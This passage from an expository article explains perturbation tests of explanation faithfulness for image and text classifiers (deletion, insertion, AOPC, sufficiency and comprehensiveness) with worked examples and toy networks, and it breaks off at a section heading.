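# Perturbation tests of explanation faithfulness: deleting and preserving points or regions

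## What explanations claim and what faithfulness means

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and puts out one number for each category in its repertoire: "dog", "cat", "airliner" and so on. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and they can take any value. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores S into probabilities P that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

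P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

An explanation of a prediction concerns either a class's raw score or its probability, and the choice matters. If the scores are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for airliner, the probability of dog is 0.87. If someone covers part of the picture and the cat score rises to 5 while the dog score stays at 5, the probability of dog drops to about 0.50, although the evidence for a dog is as strong as before. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses raw scores to generate images that fit a class, because lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability.

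Neither number shows which part of the picture mattered. To find that out, researchers compute an attribution map, which scores every input element (a pixel, a word, a time step in a recording) by how much it mattered to one chosen output. For images, people usually draw it as a heat map. Other explanations select a set of elements without scoring them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat the two forms together because people often turn a map into a selection by keeping its highest-scoring elements. A region explanation selects or scores connected groups of elements, such as a patch of an image or a stretch of a recording.

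People can also read a map strictly, taking its numbers as predictions of how much the output will change when the input changes, or loosely, taking them only as a ranking of the inputs. Some tests check the predictions. Most tests that delete or keep inputs use only the ranking, so a map that ranks inputs well can pass them even if its magnitudes are meaningless.

### The families of methods

The simplest method, from Simonyan and colleagues, uses one backward pass through the network to compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. The size of that derivative is the pixel's importance, so large values mark pixels where a tiny change would move the score most. These gradient maps tend to come out as scattered specks. They also don't directly measure the effect of deleting a pixel, which is not a tiny change.

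Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by starting from a baseline x′, for example a black image, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input x. For pixel i:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The attributions then sum to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output on the real input and on the baseline. This property is called completeness. Because of the first factor, a black pixel always gets zero attribution when the baseline is black, even if the network depends on that pixel being black.

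Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output score and works back through the network one layer at a time. A fixed rule divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed into it. The rule is meant to keep the total the same at every layer, down to the pixels.

Grad-CAM maps lack fine detail. The late layers of a convolutional network produce small grids, called feature maps, each with high values where some pattern occurs in the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. In the networks used in the paper, the resulting map has 14 by 14 cells. When it is stretched over a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and the map looks like one or two smooth blobs. A tester who removes pixels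 one at a time in Grad-CAM's order therefore removes them in clumps, whereas a gradient map's order takes them from all over the picture.

Some methods first cut the image into connected pieces of similar pixels (superpixels) and give each piece a single score. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, used SHAP in this way. SHAP masks many combinations of pieces and uses a fair-division rule from game theory to credit each piece with its share of the change in output. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Toward Faithfulness-guided Ensemble Interpretation of Neural Network*, object that segmenting first builds in a strong assumption, which nobody has shown to be true, that the network divides up a picture the way the segmentation does.

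These methods often disagree with one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sarpong and Commey attribute much of this disagreement to each method's assumptions about what counts as an absent feature, what the baseline is, and what the backward rule conserves. On that view, two maps can differ without either being wrong, because they measure slightly different things. But someone who has to act on a map still needs a way to check it against the network.

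### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the network relies on. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction, and *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) reports their argument that researchers can assess faithfulness, but not plausibility, without asking people for their judgement.

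Brain scans show how an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. One widely used dataset holds 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour, and radiologists have outlined the tumour in every slice. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reported that a network could identify the tumour type with high accuracy without any information about the tumour itself. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its questioner.) The proposed reason is that radiologists chose which slices of each brain to include, and their choice reveals the tumour type. A heat map that outlines the tumour in one of these slices would look plausible to a doctor, but it would be unfaithful if the network got its answer from the anatomy visible at that level of the head.

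Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained classifiers on this dataset once normally and once with an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the extra objective, the hottest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the share of total heat inside it rose from 11% to 18%. Of three perturbation tests of faithfulness, one improved from 0.73 to 0.78, one worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. The spread between data splits was about as large as these changes, so they are weak evidence either way, but there is no sign of a clear gain in faithfulness to match the gain in overlap. For pituitary tumours, both versions were over 94% accurate, but the hottest point fell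 inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Either Grad-CAM marks the wrong place in these images or the network uses something other than the tumour, and measuring overlap with the outline cannot show which.

A faithful explanation can also look implausible. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of on the lungs. A faithful map of that network would highlight the markers. It would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would be useful because it would expose the shortcut. Training a network to produce plausible maps does not reliably stop it from using shortcuts. In experiments with planted shortcuts, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that more plausible explanations did not imply less use of the shortcut.

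### Why researchers intervene on the input

Faithfulness is hard to check because there is usually no ground truth about how the network reached its output. The radiologists' outlines show where the tumour is, but they don't show what the network relied on. Anyone with the weights can print every number the network computes, but as Zhang and Mcmillan point out, there are millions or billions of these numbers, far too many for a person to make sense of. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions.

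One early proxy for faithfulness was agreement with a second explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues compared explanations with an occlusion map, which records how much the class score changes when a patch covers each part of the image. Across 2,510 photographs, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion map was 0.254, against 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map. Even 0.254 is weak agreement, and an occlusion map itself depends on the size of the patch and what fills it.

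A more direct test is to change the network's input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of images to find out which parts a classifier's output depended on. Sourget and colleagues did something similar with chest X-rays, using a network trained on whole images to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They measured the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of sick from healthy. The network still reached 0.86 with the lungs masked out, but fell to 0.47 when only the lungs were left, cut out along their exact outline. A heat map that highlighted only the lungs would be hard to reconcile with the score of 0.86 without them.

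Testing a map this way requires masking sets of pixels, because masking one pixel usually changes the output very little. Zhang and Mcmillan therefore define the influence of a set as the output after masking it minus the output before. The sets usually consist of the highest-ranked pixels in the map, first the top 5%, then the top 10%, and so on.

Removing the top-ranked inputs tests whether the network needed them, and keeping only those inputs tests whether they are enough. The two tests can disagree. In a photograph with two dogs, either dog may be enough for the answer "dog", so a map that marks just one of them scores well when the tester keeps only that dog and badly when the tester deletes it. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard versions of the two tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to an incomplete definition of "faithful", which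 each test completes differently, rather than to measurement error.

A perturbation test requires four choices. The first is whether to start with the most important inputs or the least important. The second is the unit to perturb, which may be single pixels, square patches or whole segments. The third is what to replace pixels with, since they cannot simply be left out. The fourth is the score that summarizes the results as a number, often the area under the curve of the output as more of the input is removed. Three medical studies made these choices, and none retrained the network. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* uses photographs of the retina. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, use breast MRI, and Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, uses mammograms.

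| Study | Order | Unit | Replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* | Most important first, in twenty steps | Pixels | Mean colour of the retina | Area under the curve of lesion probability |
| Poolpol and colleagues | Most important first, 5% at a time | Patches | Black, white, the scan's darkest value, or blocking the patch inside the network | Area under the curve of confidence |
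| Jaheen | Both orders, from 1% to 20% of the breast | Pixels | Values interpolated from neighbouring pixels | How much more the class score drops with the most important pixels gone than with the least important |

Akter and colleagues warn that changing the order, unit or replacement can change the outcome, so it is risky to compare figures from different rows.

### Out-of-distribution inputs and the random control

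Replacing parts of a scan with black squares makes it an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the network's training data. The output may then fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing, and it can be hard to tell which. When Sourget and colleagues kept a rectangle around the lungs in the chest X-rays instead of the exact lung outline, the AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.91. They suggest that the network uses something near the lungs, which the rectangle includes. That may well be right, but a lung-shaped cut-out on a blank background is also a very odd image, and the two figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

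Poolpol and colleagues showed the effect more clearly. They deleted patches from breast scans in the order given by several maps and also in random order, and measured the area under the confidence curve, where a lower value means a faster fall. When they filled the patches with a black darker than anything in the test scans, the best map scored 0.346 and the random order 0.355, with overlapping confidence intervals. By this measure, the maps seemed no better than random order. They then left the image unchanged and blocked the same patches inside the network's attention computation. The random order now scored 0.512 and the two best maps 0.336. Since the network and the maps were the same in both tests, the black patches had probably disrupted the prediction wherever they were placed.

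*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness. Attribution scores must predict, to within some tolerance, the effects of interventions of a kind the network encountered in training. This standard is strict for ordinary image classifiers, but not impossible to meet. Simonyan and colleagues happened to blank out random parts of their training images, so their network had at least been trained on images with missing parts.

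An explanation's score means little without a random control, which is the same test run with a random ranking or selection. Poolpol and colleagues' 0.346, for example, could not be interpreted without the random order. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, against 0.211 for random deletion. The paper takes this as confirmation that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on, but the comparison shows only that the ranking carries some information about what the network uses. A map that highlighted only half the evidence could also beat random deletion.

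The control also has to match the explanation in form. Removing one compact region damages an image differently from removing the same number of scattered pixels, so randomly scattered pixels are the wrong control for a region explanation. *AnswerMap* (2026), which tests maps for models that answer questions about pictures, compares removing the region a map highlights with removing a random region of the same size. Jaheen matches shape too. He fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, records how far the classifier's score drops, and subtracts the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast.

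## Deleting and preserving inputs in order of importance

If a map correctly ranks inputs by importance, the network's output should fall early when inputs are removed from the top of the ranking down, and stay high for much longer when they are removed from the bottom up. Most perturbation tests in use are versions of one of these two procedures.

### From pixel flipping to the perturbation curve

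Bach and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tried the idea on small images of handwritten digits. Their pixels ranged from −1 (white) to 1 (black), so they deleted a pixel by multiplying it by −1, which swapped black and white and gave pixel flipping its name. They ranked the pixels with LRP, the method the paper introduced, and flipped the highest-scoring pixels first. The prediction for the true digit dropped quickly, but it dropped much more slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were close to zero.

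Flipping the highest-scoring pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8, which makes sense because the blank space on the left of a 3 is evidence that the digit isn't an 8. Flipping only high-scoring background pixels was also enough to lower the prediction, so judging the map by whether its high scores fell on the pen strokes would have underrated it.

Flipping works on digits because nearly every pixel is black or white and so has an opposite. Photographs are harder to perturb. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box hides a flower well enough, but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

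Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs and to any unit of removal. The heat map supplies an ordered list of locations (r₁, r₂, …, r_L), with the most relevant first. A function g destroys the information at one location, which can be a single pixel or the neighbourhood around it. The tester starts from the intact image x and applies g again and again:

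x⁽⁰⁾ = x

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, r_k), for k = 1, …, L

Each image in the sequence carries all the earlier damage plus one new piece. The order comes from the map of the intact image and stays fixed throughout. Samek and colleagues call this order most relevant first, or MoRF. The network's output f on each image gives the perturbation curve, and they summarize it by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

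AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ] ⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over all the test images. Suppose the network's score for an image falls from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 over three removals. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4 = 0.40. If the removals follow another map and the score falls to 0.8, 0.7 and then the same 0.2, the AOPC is only (0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7)/4 = 0.25, because the score falls later.

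Many papers instead report the area under the curve, where lower is better. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) still defines pixel flipping this way. This area equals the starting score minus the AOPC, so the two measures carry the same information. For scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the area is their average, 0.50, and the AOPC is 0.40. Conventions vary slightly, and *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the intact image and divides by the number of removals, which would change the AOPC in this example from 0.40 to 0.53.

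An area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) applied pixel flipping to three explanation methods and found that the prediction score initially fell by far the fastest with integrated gradients, then levelled off. Removing 10% of the pixels in that order from a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog eliminated most of the prediction score, yet the picture looked almost intact. The removals acted as an adversarial example, a tiny change to the input that causes a wrong prediction. A steep initial fall is good evidence that the map identifies pixels to which the network is sensitive, but in this case the removals probably didn't eliminate the evidence for a dog.

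### The 2015 experiment

Samek and colleagues compared LRP maps, gradient maps, and the "deconvolution" maps of Zeiler and Fergus, which also project the output back to the pixels but discard evidence against the class. They took 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, which contains mainly objects, and from SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain scenes such as rooms and streets. They replaced non-overlapping squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, stopping after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the top of the ranking. They repeated the process ten times because the replacement values were random.

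LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, followed by deconvolution. The gradient maps had the lowest, and on SUN397 their ranking did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network used for SUN397, which was trained on MIT Places and whose gradients may be unreliable on images unlike its training data. On MIT Places images, the same network's gradient maps beat the random order, at least at first. The mismatch between training and test images is a plausible explanation, but Samek and colleagues didn't test it separately.

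The ranking is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns networks from 2015 and one choice of square and filling. One of the testers, Bach, had also helped to invent LRP. A more lasting observation is that the gap between the maps and the random order was much smaller for scenes than for objects. Samek and colleagues suggest that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so it matters less which part is deleted first.

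They also followed a network through its training on a set of small images and saw AOPC rise along with accuracy, which they took as a sign that better networks yield better heat maps. But AOPC can change with the network even when the explanation is perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two networks that add up four weighted inputs, each equal to 1. The first has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In both cases the weights are the correct explanation. Removing inputs in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first network, whose weights are more evenly spread, and 0.90 for the second, which relies mostly on one input. So an AOPC that rises during training could mean that the maps are improving, that the network is relying on fewer inputs, or both.

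### Insertion

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) paired a deletion test with an insertion test. Their deletion test sets pixels to zero in order of importance and measures the area under the class-probability curve. Their insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order. In this test the probability should rise early, so a larger area is better. They chose blur because a patch restored to a blank canvas can look like an object, as when an oval patch may pass for a balloon.

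The RISE paper used the two tests to evaluate its own explanation method. RISE shows the network thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. The paper compared RISE with Grad-CAM, with a sliding grey window, and with LIME, which hides random combinations of superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the classifiers were ResNet50 and VGG16, two standard networks.

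| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

Deletion and insertion rank the four methods in the same order on both networks, which is reassuring, but this agreement isn't guaranteed in general. RISE also has some advantage, because it computes pixel scores from the network's output on partly visible images, which is close to what insertion measures. The table doesn't include a random ranking, so we can't tell from it how far any method beats chance.

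### Keeping the top inputs means deleting the rest

Insertion produces images that a deletion test can also produce. If an image has n inputs, keeping the top k is the same as deleting the lowest n − k. Suppose a map ranks four inputs in the order a, b, c, d. The table lists which inputs are visible after each step.

| Step | Deletion, most relevant first | Deletion, least relevant first | Insertion, most relevant first |
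|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, b, c, d | a, b, c, d | none |
| 1 | b, c, d | a, b, c | a |
| 2 | c, d | a, b | a, b |
| 3 | d | a | a, b, c |
| 4 | none | none | a, b, c, d |

The insertion column is the same as the column for deletion in least-relevant-first order (LeRF), read from the bottom up. The network sees the same five images in both cases, so the area under the curve is the same. The German research centre DFKI notes this equivalence in its catalogue of explanation metrics, and also notes that inserting the least relevant inputs first is equivalent to deleting the most relevant first.

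By contrast, deletion and insertion in MoRF order share only the full and the empty image, so a map can do well on one test and badly on the other without any measurement error.

The equivalence holds only if both tests replace missing inputs with the same thing and run through all the inputs. Petsiuk and colleagues do not meet the first condition, because they set deleted pixels to zero but insert pixels into a blurred image. The formal definition in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) also allows a different replacement in each test. That paper mentions studies that do not meet the second condition because they stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Inserting the top 30% produces images that are 0% to 30% visible, while deleting the bottom 30% produces images that are 70% to 100% visible, so the two partial runs have no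 images in common.

Some researchers prefer deletion because it starts from the real image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion's early steps probe the network close to the input being explained, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank picture. This is a fair point about the early steps, where most of the fall in the network's score usually happens if the map is good, but not about the later ones, since a full deletion run also ends at a blank picture. The same paper varied the fineness of its own maps on 1,000 ImageNet images. Sharper maps scored better on deletion, while more spread-out maps scored better on insertion because, according to the paper, they bring in useful secondary information around the main evidence. Reporting only one of the two scores therefore favours either sharper or more spread-out maps.

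### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who work on language use different names for much the same pair of tests. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They call such a passage a rationale, and they use the same word for the words that an explanation selects. Let m(x) be the probability that the network gives to its predicted answer on the full text x, and r the selected words. Then:

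comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness, a deletion test, is the drop in the predicted probability when the selected words are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency, a preservation test, is the drop when only those words are kept, so a low value is good. If the probability is 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the selected words and 0.8 on those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.1.

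When an explanation ranks words instead of selecting them, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. They also call these averages AOPC. Edin and colleagues define sufficiency as comprehensiveness with the ranking reversed, which restates the equivalence from the last table. But they average over every step from the first word to the last, so their figures aren't comparable with those from the five cut-offs.

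DeYoung and colleagues ran random rankings ten times as a control. On film reviews, LIME was clearly better than random on both comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.058) and sufficiency (0.093 against 0.330). On e-SNLI, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, ranking by the network's attention weights was slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). These texts have only about 16 words or word pieces each, so the top 1% and the top 5% both come to less than one word. The network receives almost no text when only those portions are kept, which may explain why even the random ranking scores so poorly on sufficiency.

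Sufficiency can also be negative. On a reading-comprehension task, LIME's score was −0.079, so on average the network was more confident with a few selected words than with the full text, presumably because the rest of the text contained evidence for other answers. Deletion can also raise the output instead of lowering it, if the selected words were evidence against the answer.

### Searching for the smallest region

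Some researchers search for the smallest part of the image that passes the test, rather than testing a ranking. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two such regions: the smallest region that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) calls them the smallest supporting region and the smallest deletion region.

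The smallest supporting region and the smallest deletion region can look very different. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of several seals in which the smallest supporting region is a tiny area with part of one seal's face and its whiskers. A person would struggle to recognize the animal from it, but the network classifies it with more than 90% confidence. The smallest deletion region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence from all the seals.

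They wanted a single region that would do both jobs, so they trained a second network to produce a mask M that makes the following quantity as small as possible for an image X and a class c:

L(M) = λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ · f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄

TV measures how ragged the mask is, and AV measures how much of the image it covers. Φ(X, M) is the image with everything outside the mask replaced, so the third term is small when the class score stays high on the masked region alone. Φ(X, 1 − M) is the image with the masked region replaced, so the last term is small when removing that region makes the class score low. The researchers choose the weights λ, and the resulting region depends on that choice.

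Without the penalty on raggedness, a search can find a mask that changes the picture almost imperceptibly and still makes the network miss an obvious cat. The search therefore has to look for the smallest region among those that are reasonably smooth.

Dabkowski and Gal also proposed a preservation score that avoids replacement values. They crop the image to the tightest rectangle around the region, enlarge the crop and pass it to the classifier. If the crop covers a fraction a of the image and the classifier gives the class probability p, the score is log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p), and lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.16, and the whole image with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11. However, the rectangle includes surroundings that the explanation didn't select, and enlarging it changes the size and proportions of the object.

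Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tested deletion by blurring the tightest box around the highlighted area. They looked for the smallest box that suppressed the class probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The result is the box's area, which is easier to interpret than the area under a curve, but a box fits a thin or scattered explanation poorly.

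Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the need to weigh size against effect. They fix the area, say at 10% of the image, and search for the smooth mask of that area that keeps the class score highest. They repeat the search for other areas and take the smallest one at which the score reaches a chosen level, such as the score of the full image. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. In the search for deletion, blurring about 20% lowered the score about as far as blurring everything. Unlike in the picture of the seals, the evidence here is in one place, so a small region can be enough either to support the class or, when blurred, to destroy it.

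### Two toy networks

The reason deletion and preservation disagree is easiest to see in networks small enough to work out by hand. Suppose two networks each take inputs a and b, both equal to 1, and deleting an input sets it to 0. One network outputs max(a, b), and the other outputs the product a·b. With only two inputs, deleting one is the same as keeping only the other.

| Inputs left | max(a, b) | a·b |
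|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

In the max network, deleting either input changes nothing because the other is enough alone, as when a classifier needs only one dog and the picture contains two. In the product network, deleting either input destroys the output because both are needed, as when a classifier reports a bicycle only if it detects both wheels and handlebars. The inputs matter equally in both networks, but someone who only deleted single inputs would conclude that neither matters in the max network, and someone who only kept single inputs would conclude the same about the product network.

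Each test also has a blind spot for mistakes in a ranking. Add a third input, c, which neither network uses. A good map ranks the inputs a, b, c, and a faulty one ranks them a, c, b. These are the outputs as the tester deletes or inserts one input at a time:

| Ranking | Deletion, max(a, b) | Insertion, max(a, b) | Deletion, a·b | Insertion, a·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
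| a, c, b | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In the max network, only deletion detects the mistake, because the output reaches its maximum after the first input is inserted, which gives both maps a perfect insertion curve. The product network's output drops to zero after the first deletion, so only insertion detects the mistake there.

The deletion and insertion tests can rank two maps in opposite orders when a network mixes OR and AND logic. For example, a network might output half of max(a, b) plus half of c·d, with all four inputs equal to 1. The ranking c, d, a, b gives an average output of 0.5 over both the deletion and insertion curves, while a, c, d, b gives 0.6 over both. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion, so c, d, a, b scores better on deletion and a, c, d, b scores better on insertion.

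Edin and colleagues used the same two kinds of logic to calculate the best scores any explanation could reach. Their networks have four inputs in two pairs, one pair worth 0.7 and the other 0.3. If either member of a pair is enough, the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.60 and the best possible sufficiency is 0.325. If both members are needed, the figures are 0.925 and 0.65. "Either" logic therefore allows better (lower) sufficiency scores but limits comprehensiveness, and "both" logic does the reverse. The limits also differed between real language models. On one dataset, the highest comprehensiveness any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second, so they warn against comparing raw AOPC between models.

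### What each test establishes

A set of inputs is necessary for an output if the output is lost when the set is removed, and sufficient if the output remains when only that set is kept. If deleting a set lowers the output, and the values that replaced it didn't themselves cause the drop, then something in the set was necessary given the inputs left in place. If the output stays high, the remaining inputs were sufficient, but the network may still have been using the deleted ones.

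Preservation tests keep the most important inputs and replace the rest. If the output stays roughly the same, the kept inputs are sufficient, at least with that filling around them. They need not be necessary, since other inputs might have produced the same output. If the output changes, either something is missing or the mostly empty image is too unlike the network's training images. DFKI's catalogue calls what deletion measures "correctness" and what preservation measures "completeness", which is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients.

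Sometimes the output stays the same whichever inputs are deleted or preserved, so neither test can measure their importance. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, give the example of a network with three inputs that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. All three inputs are 1, and deletion sets them to 0. Whatever combination is deleted, the difference never exceeds 1 and the output stays at 0, so x₁ looks as irrelevant as x₃, which the network ignores. To address this, they also perturb input vectors near the original and estimate how often changing each feature changes the prediction. They apply the words "necessary" and "sufficient" to the perturbation rather than the input, so they call a deletion that changes the output a *sufficient* cause of the change, whereas most other papers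 would call the deleted input *necessary* for the output.

### Redundant evidence

Image classifiers often behave like the max network on photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that in some images a small patch was enough for the classification, yet removing it didn't lower the network's confidence. To measure how common this is, *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for minimal sufficient explanations, which are small sets of patches that are enough for a confident classification. It found an average of about two per image that shared no patches, and about five if any two could share one patch.

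These counts explain why the deletion test is so hard to pass. Suppose that restoring more of the image never lowers the output. Then removing a region destroys the prediction only if the region overlaps every sufficient set, because any set left intact keeps the prediction up. A map that marks only one of two dogs therefore does badly on deletion. A search that aims only for a small sufficient region will stop at one set, since marking the others enlarges the region without any benefit. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) found this problem in its own method and added a term to the objective that accounts for what the network can still recognize outside the mask.

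Satellite and aerial images are an extreme case, because a single kind of land can fill most of the picture. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) removed pixels from such an image in the order of a Grad-CAM map for agricultural land. The network's confidence that the image showed agricultural land was still 98% after they removed the most relevant 10% of pixels. It fell to 64% with half the pixels gone and 31% with 90% gone. When they instead removed the least relevant 90%, keeping only the top 10%, confidence was still 72%. The top 10% was therefore nearly enough on its own, yet removing it made almost no difference. The map may still be good, because one stretch of field looks much like another and the network loses little information when some of it is removed.

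This makes comparisons between classes unfair. In an image that is mostly farmland with a small built-up area, deletion quickly lowers the score for the built-up area but hardly changes the score for farmland, so an equally faithful map gets a better result for the smaller class. Redundancy also causes problems for a related score that correlates the attributions of the removed pixels with the drop in output. If the output barely drops whichever pixels are removed, there is almost no variation to correlate, and the result can be meaningless or undefined.

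Klotz and colleagues recommend removing the least relevant pixels first, which keeps the evidence for small classes longer and gives more balanced scores. But this order tests whether the marked pixels are sufficient for the prediction, rather than whether they are necessary. A map that marks one field and ignores nine others like it could score as well as a map that marks all ten.

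## Choosing the unit of perturbation

A tester can remove single pixels, squares, segments that follow the outlines in a picture, or whole parts of an object. The same attribution map can give a different ranking for each unit, so the choice of unit can change the score even when the network, the map and the replacement value stay the same.

### The units in use

Single pixels are the finest unit, but testers rarely run the network after changing each one. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) delete 1% of the pixels at a time from photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Each step removes about 502 pixels, which may lie anywhere in the picture.

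Fixed squares, such as the 9-by-9 squares of Samek and colleagues, are the simplest connected unit. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes a version of their test that by default blacks out 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, most relevant first. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, that covers about 13% of the image. A digit image 28 pixels wide has room for only nine such squares, so the same setting makes the test much cruder. Squares also don't follow the outlines of objects, so one square may contain half an ear and some of the lawn behind it.

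Superpixels are segments that follow the contents of the image more closely. The most common algorithm, SLIC, spreads a chosen number of centres over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre nearest to it in position and colour. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats both steps until the centres barely move. The segments are roughly equal in size and tend to stop at visible edges. But SLIC uses only colour and position, so it may split a spotted dog into many pieces or merge a white dog with the snow around it.

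Semantic segments, such as the lungs that Sourget and colleagues masked in chest X-rays, follow meaning instead of colour. Object parts, such as a bird's head or wing, are smaller semantic segments that recur across images. A person or another algorithm has to outline the segments, which can differ greatly in size.

### Turning pixel scores into region scores

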